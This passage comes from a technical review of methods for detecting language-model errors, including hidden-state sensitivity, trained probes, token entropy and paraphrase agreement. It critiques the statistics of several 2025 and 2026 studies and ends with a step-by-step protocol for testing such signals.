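Here $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$. The average over many questions is the model's semantic stability. It was 23.8% for the small model Qwen3-0.6B and rose to 55.9% after Flouro and Chadwick removed 32% of the parameters in stages and trained the rest to imitate a larger model.

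That gain did not carry over to two named tests, each with 50 prompts and ten paraphrases per prompt. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, stability rose only from 0.296 to 0.316, and on factual questions it fell from 0.440 to 0.232. Flouro and Chadwick attribute the fall to the smaller model settling on stable wrong answers, but stable answers would have raised agreement even if they were wrong. They also work for the company that develops the compression method, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

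One of their examples does show a stable error. When asked for the largest planet in different ways, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, with an agreement of 0.20. The compressed model wrongly answered "the sun" six times out of ten, with an agreement of 0.60.

Flouro and Chadwick count only disagreement between equivalent prompts as hallucination and classify consistent errors as bias or missing knowledge, so the claim in their title is true by definition. Checking for agreement across paraphrases misses consistent errors, as self-consistency does. Hidden-state sensitivity would have a clear advantage over both methods only if it detected some of these errors.

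### Predicting whether an irrelevant detail will shift confidence

Comparing answers also misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) measures such changes and tests whether a hidden state can predict them. Its benchmark contains 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the area of the laboratory floor, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave that answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest.

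The benchmark solves one of the main problems with rewording, keeping the correct answer the same. In 140 families, the changing detail is an extra quantity. A computer algebra program solves the equation for the answer and checks that this quantity does not appear in the solution. In the other 15 families, the problem states the same quantity in different units, such as 200 watts or 0.2 kilowatts, and the program checks that the conversion is exact.

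Mishra and colleagues define a family's sensitivity as the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$, compared with a base version of the problem:

$$S = \max_j \bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{base}}) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

A family counts as sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. This threshold was fixed before any probe was trained. Of the 140 families labelled for the main analysis, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 25 were sensitive for both, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem.

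The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem, the correct torque is 6.928 newton metres, and the text also mentions the torque of a separate system. Changing that other torque from 3.5 to 6.9 reduced the probability that Qwen gave the correct answer by a factor of about 23,000.

The same problem shows that stability, confidence and correctness don't always go together. Llama gave the same wrong answer, 8 newton metres, in all four versions, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about seven. Comparing answers can't detect this change. The change may have little practical importance, though, because the correct answer was extremely improbable throughout. Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer was about −46 in the base version and −56 in the version with the nearby number.

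The label also treats rises and falls differently. A family counts as stable if the three other versions all raise the probability of the correct answer, however large the rise. Among 30 stable families that Mishra and colleagues used in a later experiment, the average $S$ was −0.678, so some of these families must have shifted upwards by more than the 0.5 threshold. They could have counted as sensitive if a different version had been the base.

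#### The hidden-state probe and the entropy baseline

Measuring $S$ requires the correct answer to a question and several versions of the question, and a user normally has neither. Mishra and colleagues therefore train a probe to predict the label from Qwen's hidden states at the last prompt token, before the model answers. The main probe uses hidden states from layer 18, averaged over the four versions. They test it on each of the 135 families in the analysis, 70 of them sensitive, after training it on the other 134. A separate probe that uses only one version performs almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.747.

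The most important comparison is with a classifier that uses only token entropy and learns from the same labels. Another baseline combines nine measurements that don't need hidden states, including entropy, prompt length and the log-probability of the correct answer. The last column gives the share of sensitive families that each method misses when its threshold wrongly flags 10% of the stable ones:

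| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Fitted token entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measurements combined | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Nine measurements and hidden states | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

The hidden-state probe's advantage over entropy is 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either method. Mishra and colleagues chose layer 18 because it performed best of the 28 layers, and their interval does not account for that choice, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

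The calibration results are also mixed. The hidden-state probe has the best Brier score, but fitted entropy has a lower calibration error and misses fewer sensitive families. Both methods improve only modestly on the Brier score of 0.25 that would result from predicting a 52% chance for every family.

Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This overstates the benefit, because the nine measurements together performed worse than entropy alone. The 135 families were probably too few to learn how to combine them. The gain over entropy alone is 0.045. One of the nine measurements also requires the correct answer, so a deployed system could not use all nine.

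Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on how much the hidden states varied between the four versions, which is the closest equivalent here to hidden-state sensitivity. Its AUROC was 0.748 when it combined layers 15 to 20 and 0.731 in a separate test at layer 18. The variation was about as informative as the average hidden state. In Llama, the best layer for this kind of probe was layer 0, where the model has not yet processed the text. The probe's AUROC of 0.702 at that layer must therefore come from the words and numbers in the prompt.

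Signals based on answers did worse. Comparing the answers to two versions scored 0.668, and self-consistency scored 0.537. As in the Sydney example, repeated answers to a single version give little evidence of how the model would respond to an irrelevant change.

None of these scores measures how well a method detects wrong answers, because the label is based on a shift in confidence. There is some indirect evidence that sensitivity and correctness are linked. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly also predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly higher than the probe trained to predict sensitivity. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.738. Sensitive problems thus tend to have a lower predicted chance of a correct answer, but this difficulty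 does not account for most of the signal.

#### New problems and a causal test

A probe with fixed weights reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 families that Mishra and colleagues built after training it. Most of that success came from distinguishing two types of problem. The probe gave high scores to families that change the units, most of which were sensitive, and low scores to families that mention a similar quantity, most of which were stable. Within each type, the AUROC was 0.667 (4 of 6 pairs ranked correctly) and 0.688 (11 of 16 pairs).

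Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe by holding out whole areas of physics, but the result is hard to interpret. The AUROC was 0.750, and it averaged 0.734 after they shuffled the labels. Shuffling the sensitivity labels should have lowered it to about 0.5. If they instead shuffled which problems belonged to which area, the similar scores would be encouraging, because they would mean that a new area is no harder for the probe than a random group of problems. They conclude more cautiously that the probe has not been shown to work in new areas.

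Switching off four attention heads at layer 16 more than cancelled the fall in confidence on 20 families that were strongly sensitive to a similar quantity. The average change was 1.87 times as large as the original fall, so confidence on many of these problems still shifted, but in the opposite direction. Random disturbances of the same size removed only 2% of the fall. Accuracy on 40 other families was 70.0% with the heads on and 71.3% with them off, so a large change in how the model responded to irrelevant details barely affected accuracy. The method had no reliable effect in Llama or in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

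### What hidden states add to a strong output baseline

A hidden-state score can predict errors well on its own but add nothing to token entropy if both flag the same answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) test for this redundancy in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* by building the strongest baseline they can without hidden states, then adding a hidden-state score.

The baseline has five parts: which answer the model chose, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and the signals from generation. This last group includes token probabilities, entropy and agreement between repeated answers. Li and colleagues train a classifier on each part and another that combines the five scores. For the comparison, the combining classifier also receives a score from a classifier trained on hidden states about 70% of the way through the model. If $S^*$ is the baseline and $H$ the hidden-state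 score, the gain is

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

They use two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and has to give its official identifier. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions. In the table below, the last column divides the gain by the share of pairs that the baseline ranks wrongly, which is $1 - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$:

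| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Wrongly ranked pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

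All four 95% intervals for the gain lie above zero. On the identifier task, hidden states perform well on their own but add almost nothing to the baseline, because it is already nearly perfect.

The abstract gives the gains as about 0.004 and 0.039, which match individual results rather than the averages over the two models (0.0028 and 0.044). The first figure matches Llama's gain of 0.0040 on the identifier task. It also matches Qwen's gain of 0.0043 in an alternative version of the task, in which Li and colleagues extracted new hidden states from a separate statement about each identifier. The second matches Llama's gain of 0.0387 on multiple-choice questions after they improved the baseline.

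The improved baseline added the model's full response to the text of the option it chose. Llama usually explained its choice, and the explanation contained useful clues. The addition raised the baseline from 0.7465 to 0.7689 but hardly changed the result with hidden states, so about a third of the apparent benefit of hidden states had been available in the text. With the stronger baseline, hidden states removed 17% of Llama's wrongly ranked pairs, close to the other three results. The absolute gains therefore differ greatly between the tasks mostly because the baselines left different amounts of room for improvement.

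When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from the baseline, the gain from adding hidden states increased, but the combined system got worse. Comparing hidden states only with a weak baseline can therefore show a large gain for an inferior detector.

The identifier task is also easier than it sounds. Li and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in the official catalogues, but a real identifier for the wrong technique counts as correct. The same identifiers can appear in the training and test data, so a classifier can partly learn which ones exist. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.9826.

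This study tests static hidden states from one undisturbed run, not sensitivity. It also doesn't set an upper limit on how well sensitivity could perform, because a hidden state at one layer does not determine how far that state would move if the input changed. The same procedure could test a sensitivity ratio by adding it to the five output scores and measuring the gain. In a similar comparison with a simpler baseline, Shi and colleagues' stability score added almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B.

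### How trained probes fare when the data change

Li and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same kinds of question, but in practice users ask about things absent from the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test how they perform in that situation. Their evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, makes the training data progressively less like the test data while keeping the amount constant.

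They score each method with the prediction-rejection ratio. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the system rejects the most uncertain ones first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under the curve of answer quality against the share rejected. A value of 1 means that the method rejects answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The table compares sequence probability, which needs no training, with SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states from the middle layer. The results are for short answers:

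| Training data for the probe | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: sequence probability | Gemma-2-9B: probe | Gemma-2-9B: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mix of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
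| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The probe beats sequence probability only for Llama, and only when the training and test data match. When they differ, only one of the probes and hybrid methods in the main comparison beat sequence probability. That method, a hybrid that already included sequence probability, scored 0.59 compared with 0.57 for sequence probability alone, in the mildest setting for Llama.

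SAPLMA's score of 0.63 on familiar data also strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong with it in the original CCPS comparison.

The choice of layer and the way hidden states are combined matter much more when a probe is tested on data unlike its training data. For Llama, a top-layer probe scored 0.54 and a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when the training and test data matched. When the training data came from several datasets with a different task, the top-layer probe fell to −0.14 and the middle-layer probe to 0.35. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response was also more robust than using the last token.

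The hidden states still contain the information. Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes still worked when they trained and tested them on each dataset separately. But the relationship between the hidden states and correctness changes between datasets, so a rule that works on trivia may be wrong for summaries. They had more success with a method that relies on the probe for familiar questions and shifts towards sequence probability as the hidden states move further from the training data. On short answers, this method scored at least 0.57 for Llama and 0.61 for Gemma in every setting.

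Long answers, such as summaries, were difficult for every method. Sequence probability scored −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 on changed data. These results use an automatic measure of factual agreement. When a language model judged the answers instead, the Llama probe scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on changed data, so part of the apparent failure depends on how researchers define a good answer.

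#### Which features transfer

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 features from hidden states, attention and output probabilities, mostly with simple linear probes. The mean hidden state had the highest AUROC on familiar data, 0.828 averaged over five models and seven datasets. About 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful results.

Their transfer results for Qwen3-8B show a different order. The following AUROC values are for new datasets, first with the same type of task as in training and then with a different type:

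| Feature | Same type of task | Different type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt compared with the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Token probability | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Token entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

These values can't be compared directly with the 0.828 on familiar data, which is an average over five models. Internal variance was by far the most robust feature in the table. It combines token entropy with two measures of how widely the hidden states spread across the layers of a single run, so it is not a sensitivity measure.

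Token probability does much worse in Srey and colleagues' tests than in Stacey and colleagues' tests, partly because the two groups use it differently. Srey and colleagues average the highest probability at each token and pass the result to a trained classifier, which must learn whether high values indicate correct or wrong answers. If the relationship is weak in the training data, the classifier can learn the wrong direction and score below 0.5 on new data, as it did with entropy. Stacey and colleagues' sequence probability avoids this problem because its direction is fixed. A sensitivity probe can avoid it too if researchers decide in advance that greater movement means greater uncertainty.

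Srey and colleagues also trained probes on short benchmark answers and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, films, inventions and other subjects. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas for the best of these probes and for the best method without training:

| Model | Best pretrained probe | Best method without training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.687 | 0.684 |
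| Gemma-3-12B | 0.615 | 0.627 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.664 | 0.662 |

The differences are far smaller than the variation between subjects. Picking the best method after seeing the results also inflates the figures in both columns. For Qwen and Llama, the best untrained methods were simple summaries of the output probabilities or logits, which a single run provides. If these outputs are available, there is little reason to prefer a pretrained probe.

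An attack can disrupt a probe even more. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested an AI agent under four conditions. In one of them, a hidden-state probe detected Qwen2.5-14B's wrong tool calls with an AUROC of 0.431, compared with 0.758 for token entropy.

### Access and cost

Outsiders can test the strongest commercial models only through their outputs. As of December 2026, these models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude models. Only the developers, and people they give access to the hidden states, can measure sensitivity in these models. Everyone else can reword the question and compare the answers. Some commercial interfaces also provide token probabilities, while others return only text.

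Token probabilities also vary in quality. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) cites earlier findings that training on human preferences often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Its own results agree with other findings that written-out reasoning harms calibration. Worse calibration does not necessarily affect AUROC.

A researcher without access to a closed model's hidden states could run its text through an open model and measure that model's internal signals instead. Srey and colleagues tested this with open models as both writer and reader. When Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B, the best pretrained probe reached an average AUROC of 0.694, slightly above the 0.687 from Qwen3-8B's own internal signals. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, the best result was 0.643, and one feature fell to 0.441. Performance depends heavily on the pair of models. The method also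 measures whether the reader's internal signals mark a claim as doubtful, which may differ from the writer's uncertainty. A researcher could measure the reader's sensitivity to noise in the same way, with the same limitation.

Computing time is rarely the main objection to sensitivity when the weights are available. Wen and colleagues' 20 noisy passes took much less time than writing the response, whereas sampling nine more responses one after another would take about nine times as long as the first. Their noise scores did well on mathematics but poorly on biographies, so the choice between the methods depends more on the type of error than on computing time.

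The table below lists the labels each method needs to produce a score. It excludes labels used to convert the score into a probability or to choose a threshold.

| Signal | Access | Runs per question | Labels | What it detects | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy or logit margin | Token probabilities | 1 | None | Close competition between next tokens | Confident errors; harmless choices of phrasing |
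| Verbal confidence | Text | 1 | None | Doubt that the model states | Can disagree with the token probabilities |
| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Text | Often 5–10 answers | None | Answers that vary between attempts | The same wrong answer every time |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Text | Often 6–10 answers | None | Answers that depend on the wording | Errors that survive every wording; paraphrases that change the meaning |
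| Trained probe on hidden states | Hidden states | 1 | At least 128–256 answers | Patterns that went with errors in training | New tasks and datasets |
| CCPS | Final hidden state and output matrix | 1, plus five cheap steps per token | About 18,600 answers | Likely errors, from the response to a push away from the answer | Weak on questions about images |
| Random noise, movement of the hidden state | Model weights | 41 passes over the prompt | None | Average response to small disturbances | Hardly separates confident errors from correct answers |
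| Random noise, change in token probability | Model weights | 20 passes over the response | None | Words that depend on a context that doesn't settle them | False facts that don't depend on the preceding text |
| Movement of the hidden state between rewordings | Hidden states | About 17 passes | None, but needs other questions for comparison | Facts whose representation depends on the wording | Firmly learned falsehoods |
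| Probe on a second model that reads the text | Text, plus an open model | 1 pass by the reader | Labelled answers | Claims that the reader's internal signals mark as doubtful | Poorly matched pairs of models |

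## What can mislead a sensitivity measurement, and how to test one

A sensitivity score can rank errors well even if wrong answers are no more fragile than right ones. This happens when another variable, such as the difficulty of the question, affects both how far the hidden state moves and how likely the answer is to be wrong. A test of the score needs a separate control for each such variable.

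### Question difficulty and answer format

A sensitivity score could predict errors just by detecting hard questions. Hard questions may contain rarer words that make the hidden state move more, and models get hard questions wrong more often. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call such cues question-side information because they are the same whichever model answers. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so a classifier could predict many errors just by recognising the subject. Incomplete answer keys create similar shortcuts. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong.

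Seo and colleagues estimate how well question-side information alone predicts errors, then subtract this from the full classifier's score. The difference measures what the model's internal state adds to the question-side information. This differs from the score the state would achieve alone, because the subtraction also removes the contribution of any information the state shares with the question.

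A stricter control compares two models on the same question. When only one answers correctly, a researcher can check whether the other model's hidden state moved more, relative to its own average. Okutomi could do this with his existing sensitivity values once he had the three models' own answers.

Mixing answer formats can make hidden-state sensitivity appear to predict errors even when it doesn't within any one format. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and 40 of 100 open questions. Every open question moves the hidden state more than every yes-or-no question, but within each format the amount of movement is unrelated to correctness. The AUROC is then 0.71 over all 200 answers, although it is 0.5 within each format. Calculating AUROC separately for each format and averaging the results removes this effect.

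Researchers sometimes try to remove format statistically instead, by predicting the hidden states from format variables with a linear model and keeping only what the variables can't explain. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this with three kinds of reasoning. A probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, which fell to about 33.5%, or chance, after they removed dataset, number of answer options and response length. They conclude that format explains the entire separation. But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing dataset also removed any linear difference between the kinds of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probe had detected format or reasoning. A usable test needs both right and wrong answers in every format.

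### Length and other properties of the text

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how well answer length alone detects errors. These AUROC values are averages over three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
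| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |

EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of the ten answers spread. For each model, at least one length measure did slightly better than EigenScore. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Some correlation is unavoidable because wrong answers tended to be longer, but values this high suggest that length accounts for much of what EigenScore measures.

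Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, instead found that answer length ranked last among their methods when a language model judged the answers. It was competitive only when they graded answers by similarity to a reference answer. Some of these similarity measures mark long answers as wrong too often, so any score that rises with length seems to detect errors. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors unrelated to the score only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that correlate with the score favour some methods over others. When *The Illusion of Progress* graded answers by word overlap, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.85 to as much as 0.96, although the repetition added no new claims.

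The two studies disagree about length even with model judges, so researchers have to measure its effect on their own data. The effect also depends on the task. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.843 from length alone and 0.858 after adding confidence and the type of question. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length gave an AUROC of 0.449.

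The simplest control for answer length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length and reports an AUROC of at least 0.955 for its detector in each group, which largely rules out answer length as the explanation. Prompt length affects the sensitivity ratio itself, so it needs a separate control, either using prompts of equal length or adding noise only to the tokens they share.

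#### A baseline that reads only the text

Length is one of many clues in a written answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues reveal together. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave one classifier the hidden states and another only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and average length of sentences.

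| Method | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Text features, boosted decision trees | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hidden-state probe, five variables removed | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The five variables are the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer is a number. Removing them reduced the probe's advantage over guessing by more than a quarter.

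A weak baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that the probe must beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05. It beat the decision trees by only about 0.035, so it failed, although the advantage was clearly above zero. Against logistic regression on the same features, it would have led by 0.059 and 0.071 and passed at both sizes.

A probe trained on hidden states to locate the decisive failure in a model's reasoning also did no better than a rule based only on length. The rule, which always picks a step at the same relative position in the reasoning, came within two steps of the failure in 46.9% of cases. The probe averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The labels for the decisive step came from a small number of repeated continuations, which may have hidden some of the probe's ability.

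For sensitivity measured before the answer, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that reads only the prompt. This baseline scored 0.651 in Mishra and colleagues' physics test, so the words of the problem provided some of the signal, but less than the hidden states.

### State norm, layer and token

Dividing the movement by the norm of the hidden state (its length as a vector) can change which question ranks higher. A state with a norm of 100 that moves 8 units moves further than one with a norm of 50 that moves 5, but it moves 8% of its norm rather than 10%. Researchers should report both measures and check whether the norm of the undisturbed state alone predicts errors. If it does, the second run, with the disturbance, may be unnecessary.

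Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates AUROC. Mishra and colleagues' main test has 70 positive and 65 negative cases. At that sample size, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 28 independent useless scores would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller but not zero. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem with nested cross-validation, choosing the layer using only the training part of each split and then scoring that layer on the remaining data.

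A simple programming error can select the wrong token. Subhnil and colleagues processed texts of different lengths together and added padding at the start of the shorter ones, but did not adjust the recorded token positions. As a result, for about half of the attempts, the state they used for the final step came from an earlier step. Printing the token at each recorded position for a few examples would reveal such a shift.

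### Noise size and direction

Noise that is too weak may leave the hidden state on a plateau, while noise that is too strong may stop the model from working normally. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines models that pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. In one of these models, LoopUS, the hidden state's norm stayed normal at noise levels that broke 71% to 89% of its answers, so a normal norm does not prove that the noise is harmless. Stronger noise made LoopUS less confident but made another family of models, Ouro, more confident.

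A researcher should check that the ratio stays the same at half the noise level and also record how often the noise changes the answer.

If researchers disturb the hidden state in a chosen direction to look for fragility that random noise misses, they also need to test random directions, with disturbances of equal size, for comparison. When Sahoo and colleagues pushed hidden states towards another kind of reasoning, accuracy recovery was 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which by their formula means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the direction mattered.

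### Information already in the output

A sensitivity score may also duplicate information in the output probabilities. This is most likely for scores taken near the last layer, where the hidden state determines the logits, and for any score that measures changes in probability.

Sensitivity can look like a new signal of error when it only repeats token probability. Suppose the distance the hidden state moves depends only on token probability and grows as that probability falls. If token probability detects errors with an AUROC of 0.75, sensitivity will too. But among answers with a probability of 0.95, every hidden state will move equally far, and sensitivity's AUROC will be 0.5. Testing sensitivity among answers of equal token probability therefore shows whether it adds information. This is also where a new signal matters most, because token probability can't separate the right answers from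 the wrong ones.

Selecting all answers above a confidence threshold, as Okutomi did, is not enough, because their token probabilities can still differ widely. Even a narrow range of probabilities can be too wide near 1. Probabilities of 0.985 and 0.995 differ by only 0.01, but the odds of the chosen token are three times as high at 0.995. Matching answers on log-odds avoids this problem.

### From a group difference to a single answer

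A difference between group averages says little about single answers unless the spread within each group is also known. Suppose sensitivity follows a normal distribution in both groups, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average is higher by $\Delta$ for wrong answers. Subtracting the value for a random correct answer from that for a random wrong one gives a normal distribution with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

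$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table uses standard deviations of 20% and 30% of the mean. Both are assumptions, since Okutomi does not report the spread. The first two rows are his gaps for Llama and DeepSeek:

| Difference in averages | AUROC if the spread is 20% | AUROC if the spread is 30% |
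|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 6.1% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 19% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Suppose the spread is 20% and a threshold flags 10% of correct answers. If the gap between correct and wrong answers is 2.2%, the threshold would flag only 12% of wrong ones. A gap of 6.1% would raise that to 16%. A larger sample would not change these rates. With about 640 answers in each group, a measured gap of 2.2% would be statistically significant, but the AUROC would still be 0.53.

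### Finding no effect and showing equivalence

An interval from −15% to +17% includes zero, but it also includes differences large enough to be useful, so it does not show equivalence. To show equivalence, the whole interval must lie within a margin fixed in advance. A result can be both statistically significant and equivalent. With a margin of 5%, an interval from +1% to +4% excludes zero, but every difference in it is too small to matter.

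Okutomi found equivalence for two of his three models using a margin of 10%. But with a spread of 20%, a 10% gap would give an AUROC of 0.64, which is modest but not negligible, so the margin was probably too wide. Setting the margin in terms of AUROC would make its practical meaning clear.

Whether a result passes can also depend on how researchers apply the margin. Subhnil and colleagues trained another classifier to separate problems the model never solved from those where one step ruined a promising attempt. On average, it beat the best baseline by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. They compared these averages with their margin of 0.05, so the 8B result passed and the 4B result failed, although the two are almost identical. The intervals for both models included 0.05, so it would be more careful to conclude that both gains are real but may or may not be large enough.

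### A complete test

A test of sensitivity as an error signal could combine these controls in the following order:

1. Label the probed model's own answers. Run the model on every question with greedy decoding, and record each answer and its token probability. Have people check a sample of the grades. Subhnil and colleagues discovered that their grader had rejected some correct yes-or-no answers because the model had written "true" or "false".
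2. Fix the layer, token, noise and margin in advance, choosing them on a separate set of questions if necessary. Also decide beforehand that greater movement counts as a sign of error.
3. Match on confidence. Pair each wrong answer with a correct one that has the same format and nearly the same log-odds, then count how often the wrong answer moved more. If the true share is 53%, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 2,000 pairs. For 59%, fewer than 300 are enough.
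4. Fit a strong output baseline on all the answers. It should include token probability, entropy, logit margin, agreement between repeated answers, prompt and answer length, and format. Try decision trees as well as a linear classifier.
5. Add sensitivity and train the same kind of classifier again. Train another version with the sensitivity values shuffled between questions, to measure the effect of adding a useless input, and another with the norm of the undisturbed state in place of sensitivity.
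6. Compare the classifiers on held-out question families. All versions of a question, and all questions built from one template, should stay on the same side of the split. Then resample whole families many times, score both classifiers on each resample, and take the interval of the difference, as Mishra and colleagues did.
7. Repeat the comparison on new questions without retraining anything, then run the whole test on another model.

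The split in step 6 is easy to get wrong. Mishra and colleagues held out whole families, but 71% of the held-out families belonged to a group of similar templates that also appeared in the training data. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test attempts involved a problem from the training data. Splitting by attempt hardly changed the overall AUROC, but it raised one of their other effects for the 4B model from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

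The results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What a researcher could conclude |
|---|---|
| AUROC of sensitivity alone is close to 0.5, with the whole interval inside the margin | This probe does not usefully rank this model's errors on such questions. Other disturbances might. |
| Sensitivity works alone, but its AUROC is equivalent to 0.5 among matched answers | It mostly repeats output confidence, which is cheaper to obtain. |
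| Sensitivity works among matched answers, but its gain over the baseline lies inside the margin | It contains something that token probability lacks, but other outputs or the text provide nearly all of it. |
| The whole interval for the gain lies above the margin, but the gain disappears on new questions | It helps on questions like those in training, and users should not rely on it elsewhere. |
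| The gain also holds on new questions and another model | It is a useful addition to output signals for similar models and tasks. |
| The interval for the gain includes both zero and the margin | The test is inconclusive and needs more data. |

Even the best of these results would not show that instability causes errors. To show that, an intervention would have to reduce hidden-state movement and make more of the model's answers correct, without changing how often the model answers.
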